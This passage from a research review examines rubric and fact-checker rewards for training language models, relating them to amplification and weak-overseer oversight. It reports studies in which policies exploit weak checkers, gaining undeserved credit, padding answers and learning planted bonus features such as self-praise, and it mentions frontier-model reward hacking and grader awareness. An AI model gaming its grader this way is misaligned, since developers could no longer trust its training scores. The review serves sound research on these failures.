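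*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) makes more use of the structure. It groups the criteria by the ability they test and uses the groups to strengthen a policy's weak abilities during training. On scientific questions, this raised scores by up to 7.4 points over the starting policy and 7.6 over training that ignored the structure. The groups guide how the policy learns, but they don't provide a better verdict on the whole answer.

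### The missing second round

These rewards are also shallow because they leave out amplification's repeated rounds. Most training runs use the same checker throughout, so every improvement in the policy narrows its gap with the checker. With enough training, the policy may overtake it.

*ARBOR* (2026) avoids part of this problem for search agents. It keeps a shared store of criteria, adding new ones during training and retiring outdated ones. The paper also lists several other systems that change their rubrics, or the model that writes them, during training. In these systems, the standard can change along with the policy without requiring the policy to take over any of the overseer's work.

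The clearest exception is the method in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026). They first teach Qwen3-8B to use search tools. For each training question, the model searches for relevant facts and common mistakes, then writes a list of separate requirements. A judge model marks whether an answer meets each requirement, and the policy is trained with the average mark as its reward. The improved policy then researches and writes the rubrics for the next round.

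Mei and colleagues ran three rounds of 1,000 questions each. After the first, the policy scored 57.0 on GPQA and 84.0 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. These results were better than those from training with GPT-5's rubrics, but the policy had also become more specialised, improving on reasoning tasks and getting worse on research tasks. The later rounds corrected much of this imbalance, and the policy had its best overall results after the third, with 85.3 on MMLU.

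The comparison between the first round and GPT-5's rubrics is reasonably fair because both used 1,000 training examples. The third-round policy had trained on three times as many, so its lead over the GPT-5 version could come partly from the extra training. Mei and colleagues also reused the same questions in each round. But MMLU has known answers, so the gains there can't be a side effect of the policy writing its own criteria.

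This is a real second round, but the roles differ from those in amplification. In amplification, the overseer asks the subquestions and the improved model helps answer them, whereas here the improved model chooses the questions and a separate judge answers them. That makes better rubrics possible, but it also means the policy helps choose what its successor will have to do well. If the policy missed a fault, the next rubric could omit it, and the judge would not check for it.

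### Can people split hard problems at all?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the untested part of the theory is the part most likely to fail. He accepts that some problems split well, as in production lines and competitive markets. But a method for aligning AI would need to split nearly every problem it is applied to, including the subproblems, and a single problem that nobody could split might ruin the result. By this standard, a successful claim-level reward is weak evidence, because checking facts is more like running a production line than designing a transit system.

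The worry grows with depth, as a rough calculation shows. A tree that splits each question into three subquestions for five levels contains 121 splits. If each split has a 99% chance of being sound and one bad split spoils the answer, the whole tree has about a 30% chance of being sound.

Wentworth's main evidence is that human organisations struggle to coordinate even when they can hire more people. Wei Dai replied that this may not carry over, because employees have different interests, while copies of one helper could share a goal, and a tree of copies would have almost unlimited free labour. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people with broadly shared goals still have many coordination problems. He also expects persuasive messages to spread up a large tree whether or not they are true, because people at each level choose what to pass on. Another participant asked whether regular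 experiments would limit this.

Rohin Shah, who writes about AI alignment research, answered a similar doubt by pointing to scale. The hope is to approximate a tree of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) people. At that size, the reasoning need not resemble anything one person does, and it becomes more feasible to try something closer to every possible way of splitting a question. A bad split would then matter less, provided that someone higher in the tree could recognise a good one.

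Mei and colleagues ran three rounds of amplification, but reaching that depth would take 99 even with perfect distillation. Shah guessed that imperfect distillation might multiply this by 100, to nearly 10,000 rounds.

Part of Wentworth's objection doesn't apply to factored evaluation, because it only requires decomposing the judging. Ought's results suggest that judging can be hard to decompose too, even though each text was a single film review and the experts had chosen claims whose truth they considered clear after reading it.

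Shah did not expect a small group of people to solve hard textbook exercises by decomposition without additional tricks, even if amplification would eventually work. If he is right, neither Ought's modest accuracy nor the good results from rewards with one level of decomposition are much evidence about whether the theory is true. A test that could give strong evidence for or against it would then need many more levels than anyone has tried.

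## Checking by looking up and checking by reasoning

Even a deep tree would be a weak test of amplification if the overseer did well only because it had information the policy lacked. A checker can have two kinds of advantage over the policy. It has an information advantage if it can see a document that the policy can't, such as a page of search results. It has a reasoning advantage if it has the same information but gets further by thinking for longer.

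Amplification relies on reasoning, since the copies of X that H asks for help have no information that X lacks. Amplify(X) should outperform X because several copies working on subquestions can reach conclusions that one copy can't reach in a single pass.

Lookups still have a place in the theory, at the leaves of the tree. Ought's judges settled their smallest questions by reading quotations, but they still knew less about the text than the experts they were judging. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' training run, the checkers had the information advantage because only they could search the web. These rewards don't test the inference above the leaves.

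An information advantage also tends to shrink as models improve. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a language model had answered hard questions better than either could alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests a simple strategy of answering from memory when possible and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy only works while people know things the model doesn't. In their new experiment, people could research a model's answers online, and they became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong.

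### A claim that a search can only partly settle

Suppose an answer states that drug D was the first drug to halve deaths from disease X. This claim has four parts.

| Part | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| A trial compared D with standard care | The trial report |
| 40 of 400 patients on D died, against 80 of 400 on standard care | The trial report |
| D caused the difference | Judging whether anything else differed between the two groups |
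| No earlier drug had halved deaths | Finding every earlier candidate and deciding which ones count |

A search can settle the first two parts. The third takes some judgement, although a good trial report supplies most of what is needed. The fourth is the hardest, because a search can turn up an earlier drug but can't prove that there wasn't one.

Suppose the search finds drug E. Five years before D's trial, one hospital began using E, and its death rate from X fell from 30% to 14%. But the hospital also opened an intensive-care unit that year. Whether E was first depends on how much of the fall the new unit caused, and the answer may not be on any page. An amplified overseer would split the question again, for instance by asking how death rates changed at hospitals that opened such units without using E. Some of these smaller questions can be looked up too, but someone has to think of them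 and combine the answers.

A checker like VeriScore might accept the claim without any of this work. If the manufacturer's press release calls D the first drug to halve deaths, the search results support the claim. Once someone has published a conclusion, the checker can look it up instead of inferring it, but the verdict is then only as reliable as the publisher's reasoning.

The inference can also be lost when facts are extracted from an answer, before they are checked. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine 451 facts that SAFE, an automatic fact-checker, had extracted from models' answers. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted an average of 24.5 facts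 per answer and missed 1.24 causal or time relations. Those missed relations are few, but an answer to a causal question may depend on them.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained an 8B model to identify such relations before splitting a sentence and preserve them in the parts. Accuracy (F1, out of 100) averaged 71.8 over six tests, compared with 69.8 for VeriScore's way of splitting. The causal claim now reaches the checker intact, but the checker, a 7B model with a few retrieved passages, still has to make the inference in one step. Magomere and colleagues used the system only for evaluation.

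### SAFE and the errors of lookup checkers

Google DeepMind introduced SAFE in 2024 to measure how accurate language models are, not to train them. As *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes it, a model splits an answer into facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. For each relevant fact, it then runs up to five rounds of Google searches before giving a verdict.

According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, and was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. If the sample was representative, SAFE was wrong and the annotators right on about 7% of all the facts. Both may also have been wrong on some of the facts they agreed on. SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as the annotators. DeepMind called SAFE's performance superhuman, but the AI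 researcher Gary Marcus objected that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

Better-qualified annotators often disagree too. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students gave the same verdict on 73% of 200 claims, and the small model GPT-5-nano agreed with each of them slightly more often than they agreed with each other. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), VeriScore agreed with people on 69% of scientific claims, close to the 72% on which people agreed with each other. But the annotators relied mainly on VeriScore's own search results, which may have raised the 69% figure.

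In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested specialists with PhD-level training on claims from research reports in their own fields. The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the claims whose correct verdicts the researchers already knew. Four fifths of these claims were unsupported, so rejecting every one would have scored about 80%. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of judging disputes between an existing verdict and a model's challenge to it, with the evidence for both in front of them.

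A policy can exploit a checker that accepts too much, so the direction of a checker's errors matters for training. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore mostly errs by rejecting true claims. The faster version by Rajendhran and colleagues mostly makes the opposite error. In a hand check of 401 verdicts, about 8.5% were wrong, and three quarters of those errors accepted a claim that the evidence didn't support. Using the faster version may therefore make the reward easier to exploit.

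### Finding evidence and using it

A checker can reach a wrong verdict because it never found the evidence or because it misjudged what it found. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by having a 9B model check the same 293 claims twice. The first time, the model searched small collections built from the evidence human annotators had used. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

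The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and in 33 of those cases the evidence was complete. The model itself gave that answer in 15 of the 33. In the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, which automatic consistency rules then overturned. One of these 18 claims was that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions. The model found a sentence stating that it does and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because of the mismatch, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information".

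The second time, the model searched full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, so it depends heavily on access to the right source. Letting the model plan questions or search again did not recover the loss.

The extra steps only helped choose which passages to read. The final judge never saw the intermediate answers and still made its decision in one step, so this result is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks. Huang and colleagues' checker instead reads the whole report for context, asks detailed questions about each document it finds, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. On claims from research reports, it was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE and 14.3 points more accurate than an existing research agent adapted for checking. But it both reads more and reasons more, so we can't credit the gain to reasoning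 alone.

### Checkers that don't search during training

Some training methods avoid live searches, but their checkers can still have an information advantage. In KLCF, the checklist method of Li and colleagues, the checklist and the small truthfulness model behind the reward both come from earlier checks against Wikipedia.

Li and colleagues used the method as a reward for Qwen2.5-14B. In the table, recall measures the number of supported facts against a target of 32, and the win rate compares overall quality on a separate benchmark.

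| Reward | FActScore (%) | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8 | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| FActScore with live lookups | 54.8 | 0.473 | 0.532 | 54.7 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6 | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8 |
| Both | 61.2 | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6 |

The truthfulness model alone made the policy much more precise but much less informative, and adding the checklist restored the detail. The combined reward beat live lookups on every measure shown. It needed 20 hours of one-off preparation, but then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for live lookups. This is good evidence that a checker doesn't need to search while the policy trains if the searching is done beforehand.

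Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, present a method called CURE, in which the policy attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each of its claims. CURE does rely on retrieval in training, because VeriScore decides which claims are correct. After teaching the policy the format, Liu and Wang train its confidence on pairs of answers that make the same claims but rate them differently. They then train for accuracy with a claim-level reward:

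R = Σ (z − 0.6)

For each claim, z is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if not. An answer that is off topic or breaks the format scores −1 instead. Including a claim that has probability p of being correct changes the expected reward by p − 0.6, so the policy gains only when p is above 0.6. This reward does not depend on the stated confidence. After training, the system drops claims whose stated confidence is below a chosen level and writes the answer from the rest.

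On Llama-3.1-8B, CURE reached 84.4% accuracy on FactBench and 65.9% on biographies, compared with published figures of 77.1% and 47.1% for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method. Confidence training raised FactBench accuracy from 78.1% to 82.5%, and the accuracy reward then added 1.9 points. The answers in each pair made the same claims, so the policy was probably learning which of its claims were likely to be correct rather than learning new facts. It still ranks a correct claim above an incorrect one only about two thirds of the time.

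*Only Say What You Know* gets a similar effect without a claim-level reward. VeriScore labels each step of the policy's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, GPT-5 removes the unreliable material from the answer, and the policy learns to reproduce both the labels and the revised answer. This raised Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 71.8 on VeriScore's combined measure, compared with about 68 after training with either a VeriScore reward or Binary RAR. GPT-5's editing may account for part of the difference, but the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from the search verdicts, whether the policy receives them as a reward or as examples to copy.

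### Checkers trained to search and reason

Other researchers have trained the checker instead of the policy. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models with 3 billion parameters to plan a check, search up to three times, reason about the results, and give a verdict with a list of evidence. They compared each verdict and its evidence with human annotations. The reward was:

R = 2 · v · (correct verdict) + (evidence overlap) + (correct format)

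The weight v is 1 if the checker cites all the annotated evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. When the annotated verdict is "not enough information", v is always 1. He and colleagues added this weight because a checker can guess the verdict correctly after verifying only one part of a claim. In a run without the weight, the Qwen checker's coverage of the evidence fell sharply after about sixty steps, as it learned a shortcut.

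The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B before and after training. In the last two columns, a verdict counts as correct only if the cited evidence is also right.

| Benchmark | Verdict before (%) | Verdict after (%) | Verdict and evidence before (%) | Verdict and evidence after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6 | 61.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| EX-FEVER | 42.7 | 61.1 | 17.6 | 31.7 |
| FEVER | 62.8 | 69.6 | 19.0 | 49.1 |
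| SciFact | 54.4 | 63.4 | 22.8 | 38.8 |
| HoVer | 62.3 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 53.7 |

On FEVER, where most claims are short single sentences, the checker improved far more at citing the right evidence than at reaching the right verdict. On HoVer, which requires combining facts from two to four Wikipedia articles, the Qwen checker's verdicts hardly improved. A 3B Llama checker gained 9.4 points on HoVer, so the weak result may be specific to Qwen. The training clearly improved searching, but the evidence that it improved reasoning is less consistent.

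*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) comes closer to isolating reasoning because its checker never searches. Given a claim and a document, the checker generates questions, answers them from the document, and gives a verdict. The checker is Qwen2.5-7B, trained with seven rewards, two of which concern the step from the answers to the verdict. The coverage reward depends on whether a 32B judge can reach the correct verdict from the claim and the answers, without seeing the document. For the necessity reward, the judge tries again with each answer removed in turn. A question scores 1 if the judge is right only with its answer, 0.5 if the judge is right either way, −1 if the judge is right only without it, and 0 if the judge is wrong either way. The lowest-scoring question determines the reward.

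The coverage reward resembles a root judgement, since the judge has to decide what the answers jointly imply. It also exposes a missing question, because the judge can't go back to the document to fill the gap.

This table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on true claims and on false ones. Every method uses Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Nine benchmarks similar to the training data (%) | Two unfamiliar benchmarks (%) |
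|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then verdict | 83.3 | 68.5 |
| Best of eight earlier splitting methods | 81.9 | 67.0 |
| DecomposeRL | 86.3 | 69.8 |
| DecomposeRL without the coverage reward | 86.2 | 65.9 |
| DecomposeRL without the necessity reward | 86.2 | 65.0 |

None of the eight earlier methods beat a plain verdict on the familiar benchmarks. After training, splitting beat a plain verdict by 2.6 points on those benchmarks and step-by-step reasoning by 1.3 points on the unfamiliar ones. Without either of the two rewards, it did worse than step-by-step reasoning on the unfamiliar benchmarks. These results modestly support the theory's emphasis on how the parts combine.

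Roy Dipta and colleagues did not train the same model on the same claims to give verdicts directly, so some of the improvement may come from the training rather than from splitting. Their checker also asks and answers all its questions in one continuous text, so the checks are not isolated from one another. Like He and colleagues, they tested their checker as an evaluator and did not use it to train a policy that writes answers.

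### Rubrics as stored expertise

A rubric lets a checker benefit from reasoning that it doesn't do itself. In Gunjal and colleagues' question about severe acidosis, someone had to understand why the full calculated dose of sodium bicarbonate, 780 milliequivalents, was dangerous. Once the rubric states that a good answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, the checker only has to find that number in the answer, even if it doesn't understand why the full dose would be wrong.

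The expertise in a rubric can come from stored information or from extra reasoning. If the rubric's author works from a reference answer or search results, as in many of these systems, much of the expertise is stored information. KLCF's checklist is an extreme case, since it is a list of facts that someone has already looked up. The author may also have had longer to think about the question, or have compared several attempts at it.

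Stored reasoning is compatible with amplification. An overseer could spend many steps working out what a good answer needs, then write the result as a rubric for a checker that uses less compute. Training with that rubric would test amplification if the overseer had produced it by delegating questions to copies of the policy. In most rubric training, the rubric's author is instead a stronger model or a person, so the results show that expertise can pass from a strong author to a weaker policy, but not where the expertise would come from if no stronger author existed.

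### Which results bear on amplification

The VeriScore rewards, KLCF and CURE show that a policy can learn from looked-up verdicts to leave out claims it would have got wrong. This is evidence about access to sources. The result would hold even if amplification didn't work at all, because the policy could learn the same thing from an accurate answer key.

Shao and colleagues' research agent is more relevant because the policy could search the web itself. The policy still improved when the model it had started from wrote and judged the rubrics. That model did so partly by comparing several reports, which is a way of thinking for longer. This is the best sign so far that a policy can learn from an overseer's extra reasoning, although the overseer didn't split questions among copies of itself.

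DecomposeRL shows a gain from asking more questions about the same document, but no policy learns from the verdicts. A direct test would train a policy on verdicts reached this way. The policy and the checker would start from the same model and have the same documents, and the checker's only advantage would be the number of subquestions it could ask. Comparing this policy with one trained on the same checker's single-pass verdicts would show how much the subquestions added.

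## Checkers weaker than the policy they grade

Factored evaluation is meant for an overseer weaker than the system it judges, but in most published training runs the checker is stronger than the policy.

### Who checks whom

Most research on how policies exploit their checkers also uses a checker stronger than the policy. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies of up to 8B parameters against GPT-4o-mini. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used 27B judges for a 4B policy. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges for another 4B policy, all probably stronger than the policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using a weaker checker, with judges as small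 as 1.7B.

| Run | Policy | Checker | What else the checker had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Web search |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 8B | Qwen3-32B | Stored web pages |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | A 72B model | A checklist |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPT models, or Qwen3-8B in one test | Rubrics based on searches |
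| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 14B, 32B | GPT-4o-mini, or GPT-OSS-120B for the 7B policy | A rubric |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B, 8B | GPT-4o-mini | A rubric |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-27B | A rubric |
| Liu, Harrington and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Five models, from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3-235B | A rubric |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B to 14B | Training on a 120B model's scores |

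Parameter counts are only a rough guide to strength, since a newer small model can outperform an older large one. In these papers, "weak" usually means weaker than the best available judges. Mahmoud and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as the weak checker, although it is probably more capable than the 7B policy it grades and about as capable as the 32B one.

A checker can make up for being weaker than the policy if it has information the policy lacks, as SAFE does through web search. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives the judge a source passage that the policy never sees. Smaller checkers also cost less to run, which gives developers a reason to use them. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains an 8B checker to reproduce the verdicts of a 32B model, because the checker has to grade a very large number of answers.

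A leading laboratory has no checker stronger than its best model. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it is fixing or removing training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "unverbalized grader awareness" in training, meaning signs that a model is aware of a grader without mentioning it. Reward hacking is evidently still a problem for frontier models, but this is not evidence about rubric checkers in particular.

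### Measuring exploitation

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the checker. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the policy's answers against the same rubrics the checker used, so different rubrics can't explain disagreements between the panel and the checker.

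Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the checker had just started to credit and asked how many of them the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

For each criterion, w is the weight, N is 1 if the checker credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. N and J are each 0 otherwise. If the checker newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. The rate is a cautious estimate because a criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as rejected.

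The table compares this rate with the checkers' errors before training, measured against the panel's majority verdict.

| Subject | Checker | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit (%) | Verdicts that wrongly refused it (%) | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 15–21%, no upward trend |
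| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 4.4 | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5 | 2.4 | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The level of the rate is hard to interpret because a checker that makes random mistakes will keep crediting new criteria by accident, and these accidents make up a larger share of the total once the policy's real progress slows. But random mistakes at a steady rate would not explain why the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off.

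Results on HealthBench, an outside test, support the same conclusion. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the checker peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed near that score.

Small differences between checkers had large effects. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the checkers with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members, and GPT-4o-mini was only four to six points behind. But in training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits.

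With GPT-4o-mini grading medical answers, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for each of the 7B, 14B and 32B policies, although the larger policies earned better scores from the panel. If exploitation got much worse as the policy came closer to the checker in ability, the rate should have risen faster for the 32B policy. The similar increases suggest that, over this range of sizes, the checker's reliability mattered more than how much stronger it was than the policy.

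### How a checker gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 53,447 incorrect credits into three types.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things, and the checker accepts an answer with only some of them.
- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The answer never makes the required point, but the checker infers it from the context or overlooks a missing reason or qualification.
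- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The checker accepts a related idea, or an answer on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The criterion about sodium bicarbonate that asked an answer to show its steps and then adjust for safety invites the first kind of mistake.

The weak checker made far more mistakes than the stronger one, but the mix of mistakes hardly varied between the two checkers or during training.

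Splitting compound criteria might help. In nearly a third of all cases, the criterion required two things and the checker accepted just one, which would be less likely if each were a separate criterion. However, the policy could then earn partial credit for giving the steps without the safety adjustment, so the formula would also have to make one item depend on the other. Checking each existing criterion in a separate call is unlikely to be enough. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried this on medical answers, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

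They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the policy's probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, this measure followed the panel's score closely and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. GPT-4o-mini's own reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop training.

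### When the rubric is the problem

A second problem remained after a better checker replaced GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but judges from the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

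The judges without a rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers were 2.8 times as long after training as before.

The rubrics explain much of this, because 90.2% of their weight was on things an answer should contain. Only 8.6% was on avoiding faults or getting facts right, and the rest fitted neither group. Over training, the share of content criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the criteria for faults and accuracy fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

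A constructed example shows why a better checker can't fix this. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria: 18 for including particular content, one for avoiding false statements, and one for avoiding padding. A short, accurate answer covers ten of the content points and meets both of the other criteria, so it scores 12. A long answer covers 14 content points but is padded and contains false statements, so it scores 14. A perfect checker would give exactly these scores, and training would favour the long answer. If the rubric had no criterion about false statements, even a checker that noticed every one couldn't deduct points for them.

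The evidence that the rubric caused the decline is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once. They also told the judges without a rubric to mark down padding and count false claims, so those judges were looking for the faults that the rubrics neglected. Even so, a medical answer with more errors is worse, and the three judges agreed on the direction of the change.

Overall quality fell less with the better checker. On medical questions it fell 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, and on scientific questions it fell 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even the best of these four policies beat the untrained model on only 37.6% of prompts when the judges had no rubric.

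This is again the problem of the missing root judgement. Frontier models could make that judgement here because they can judge a 7B model's medical answers as a whole. An overseer weaker than the policy may not be able to, and then nobody would notice that the rubric had rewarded the wrong thing.

### Exploitation without a stronger policy

A policy can exploit its checker without being the more capable model. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both graded the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks.

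For the 8B policy on HealthBench-Hard, the scores given by Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini rose together until about step 240. Sonnet's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. A similar decline occurred with the 1.7B policy, which is much weaker than GPT-4o-mini.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues drop a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8B policy, with the late score averaged over steps 400 to 600.

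| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best (%) | HealthBench-Hard, late (%) | ResearchQA, best (%) | ResearchQA, late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On ResearchQA, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would give a policy that scores 67.5, well above the late dropout runs. But finding that point requires a better judge or a warning sign like Mahmoud and colleagues' measure.

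Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward much the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved Sonnet's scores further. Neither version adds anything the rubric left out, and averaged over many steps, dropout rewards the same things as the full rubric.

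Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately added weaknesses to a checker to study how a policy finds them. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer. They tested four features (a set of favoured words, a particular format, a blessing, and self-praise), each on instruction-following and health questions. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

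Exploitation began earlier when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and its exploitation began at step 478. The policy only had to produce the feature by chance often enough for training to reinforce it, so it could exploit a judge nearly seven times its size without modelling how the judge graded.

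Ordinary rubric training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. An artificial bonus is simpler than a real judge's bias, so these experiments are better evidence about how exploitation starts than about how common it is.

### Which errors training can tolerate

In Gupta and Joshi's review, random checker errors mostly slow learning, which then proceeds at a rate proportional to:

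J = 1 − a − r

Here a is the share of bad answers the checker accepts, and r is the share of good answers it rejects. A checker that accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones has a J of 0.7.

In one experiment, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of maths questions, which reduces J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. This tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed.

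The formula doesn't cover errors that a policy can learn to trigger. In one run, a judge scored phrases that usually open a chain of reasoning too highly, and 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:".

A checker that rejects correct answers is usually less dangerous than one that accepts wrong ones, but it can make a policy useless. *TruthRL* (2025) trains policies of 3B to 32B parameters to answer correctly or abstain. With a simple matching rule instead of a language model as the checker, the policy abstained on the vast majority of questions.

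The review's most worrying result for weak overseers is that a checker without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Researchers measured this outside training, so it doesn't include the effect of any search, deliberate or accidental, for the checker's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that developers can learn little from a checker's accuracy before training about how reliable it will remain once training starts.

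Occasional help from a reliable judge may not be enough. In a controlled experiment from the review, consulting a perfect checker every ten steps prevented the milder failures, but preventing collapse required consulting it every two steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the policies have more than 32B parameters.

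### When a cheaper judge does as well

A judge's reputation is a poor guide to how well the policy it trains will perform. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five different judges and the same rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to 0.339, level with the policy trained using DeepSeek-V3.1 and ahead of the one trained using GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.322. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, but the ranking was similar when a judge from another family graded it.

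That seems to contradict Mahmoud and colleagues, who got much better results from GPT-OSS-120B. One difference is that these judges read the whole rubric and gave a single score instead of a verdict on every criterion, so GPT-4o-mini's mistakes about individual criteria may matter less. The training data and policies also differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker also made the policy write very long answers. Answers were capped at about 4,000 characters, and 97% reached the cap, compared with 43% when GPT-4o-mini was the checker and 4% before training. Adding a length penalty made the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini write much shorter answers and slightly raised its score.

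Two judges did better than one only when training took their disagreements into account. Averaging the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek gave 0.307, between the results for each judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most raised this to 0.347. The best pair, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, reached 0.364 with the same filter and more weight on the judge that was more certain. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may weaken oversight by throwing out cases in which one judge spotted a danger that the other missed.

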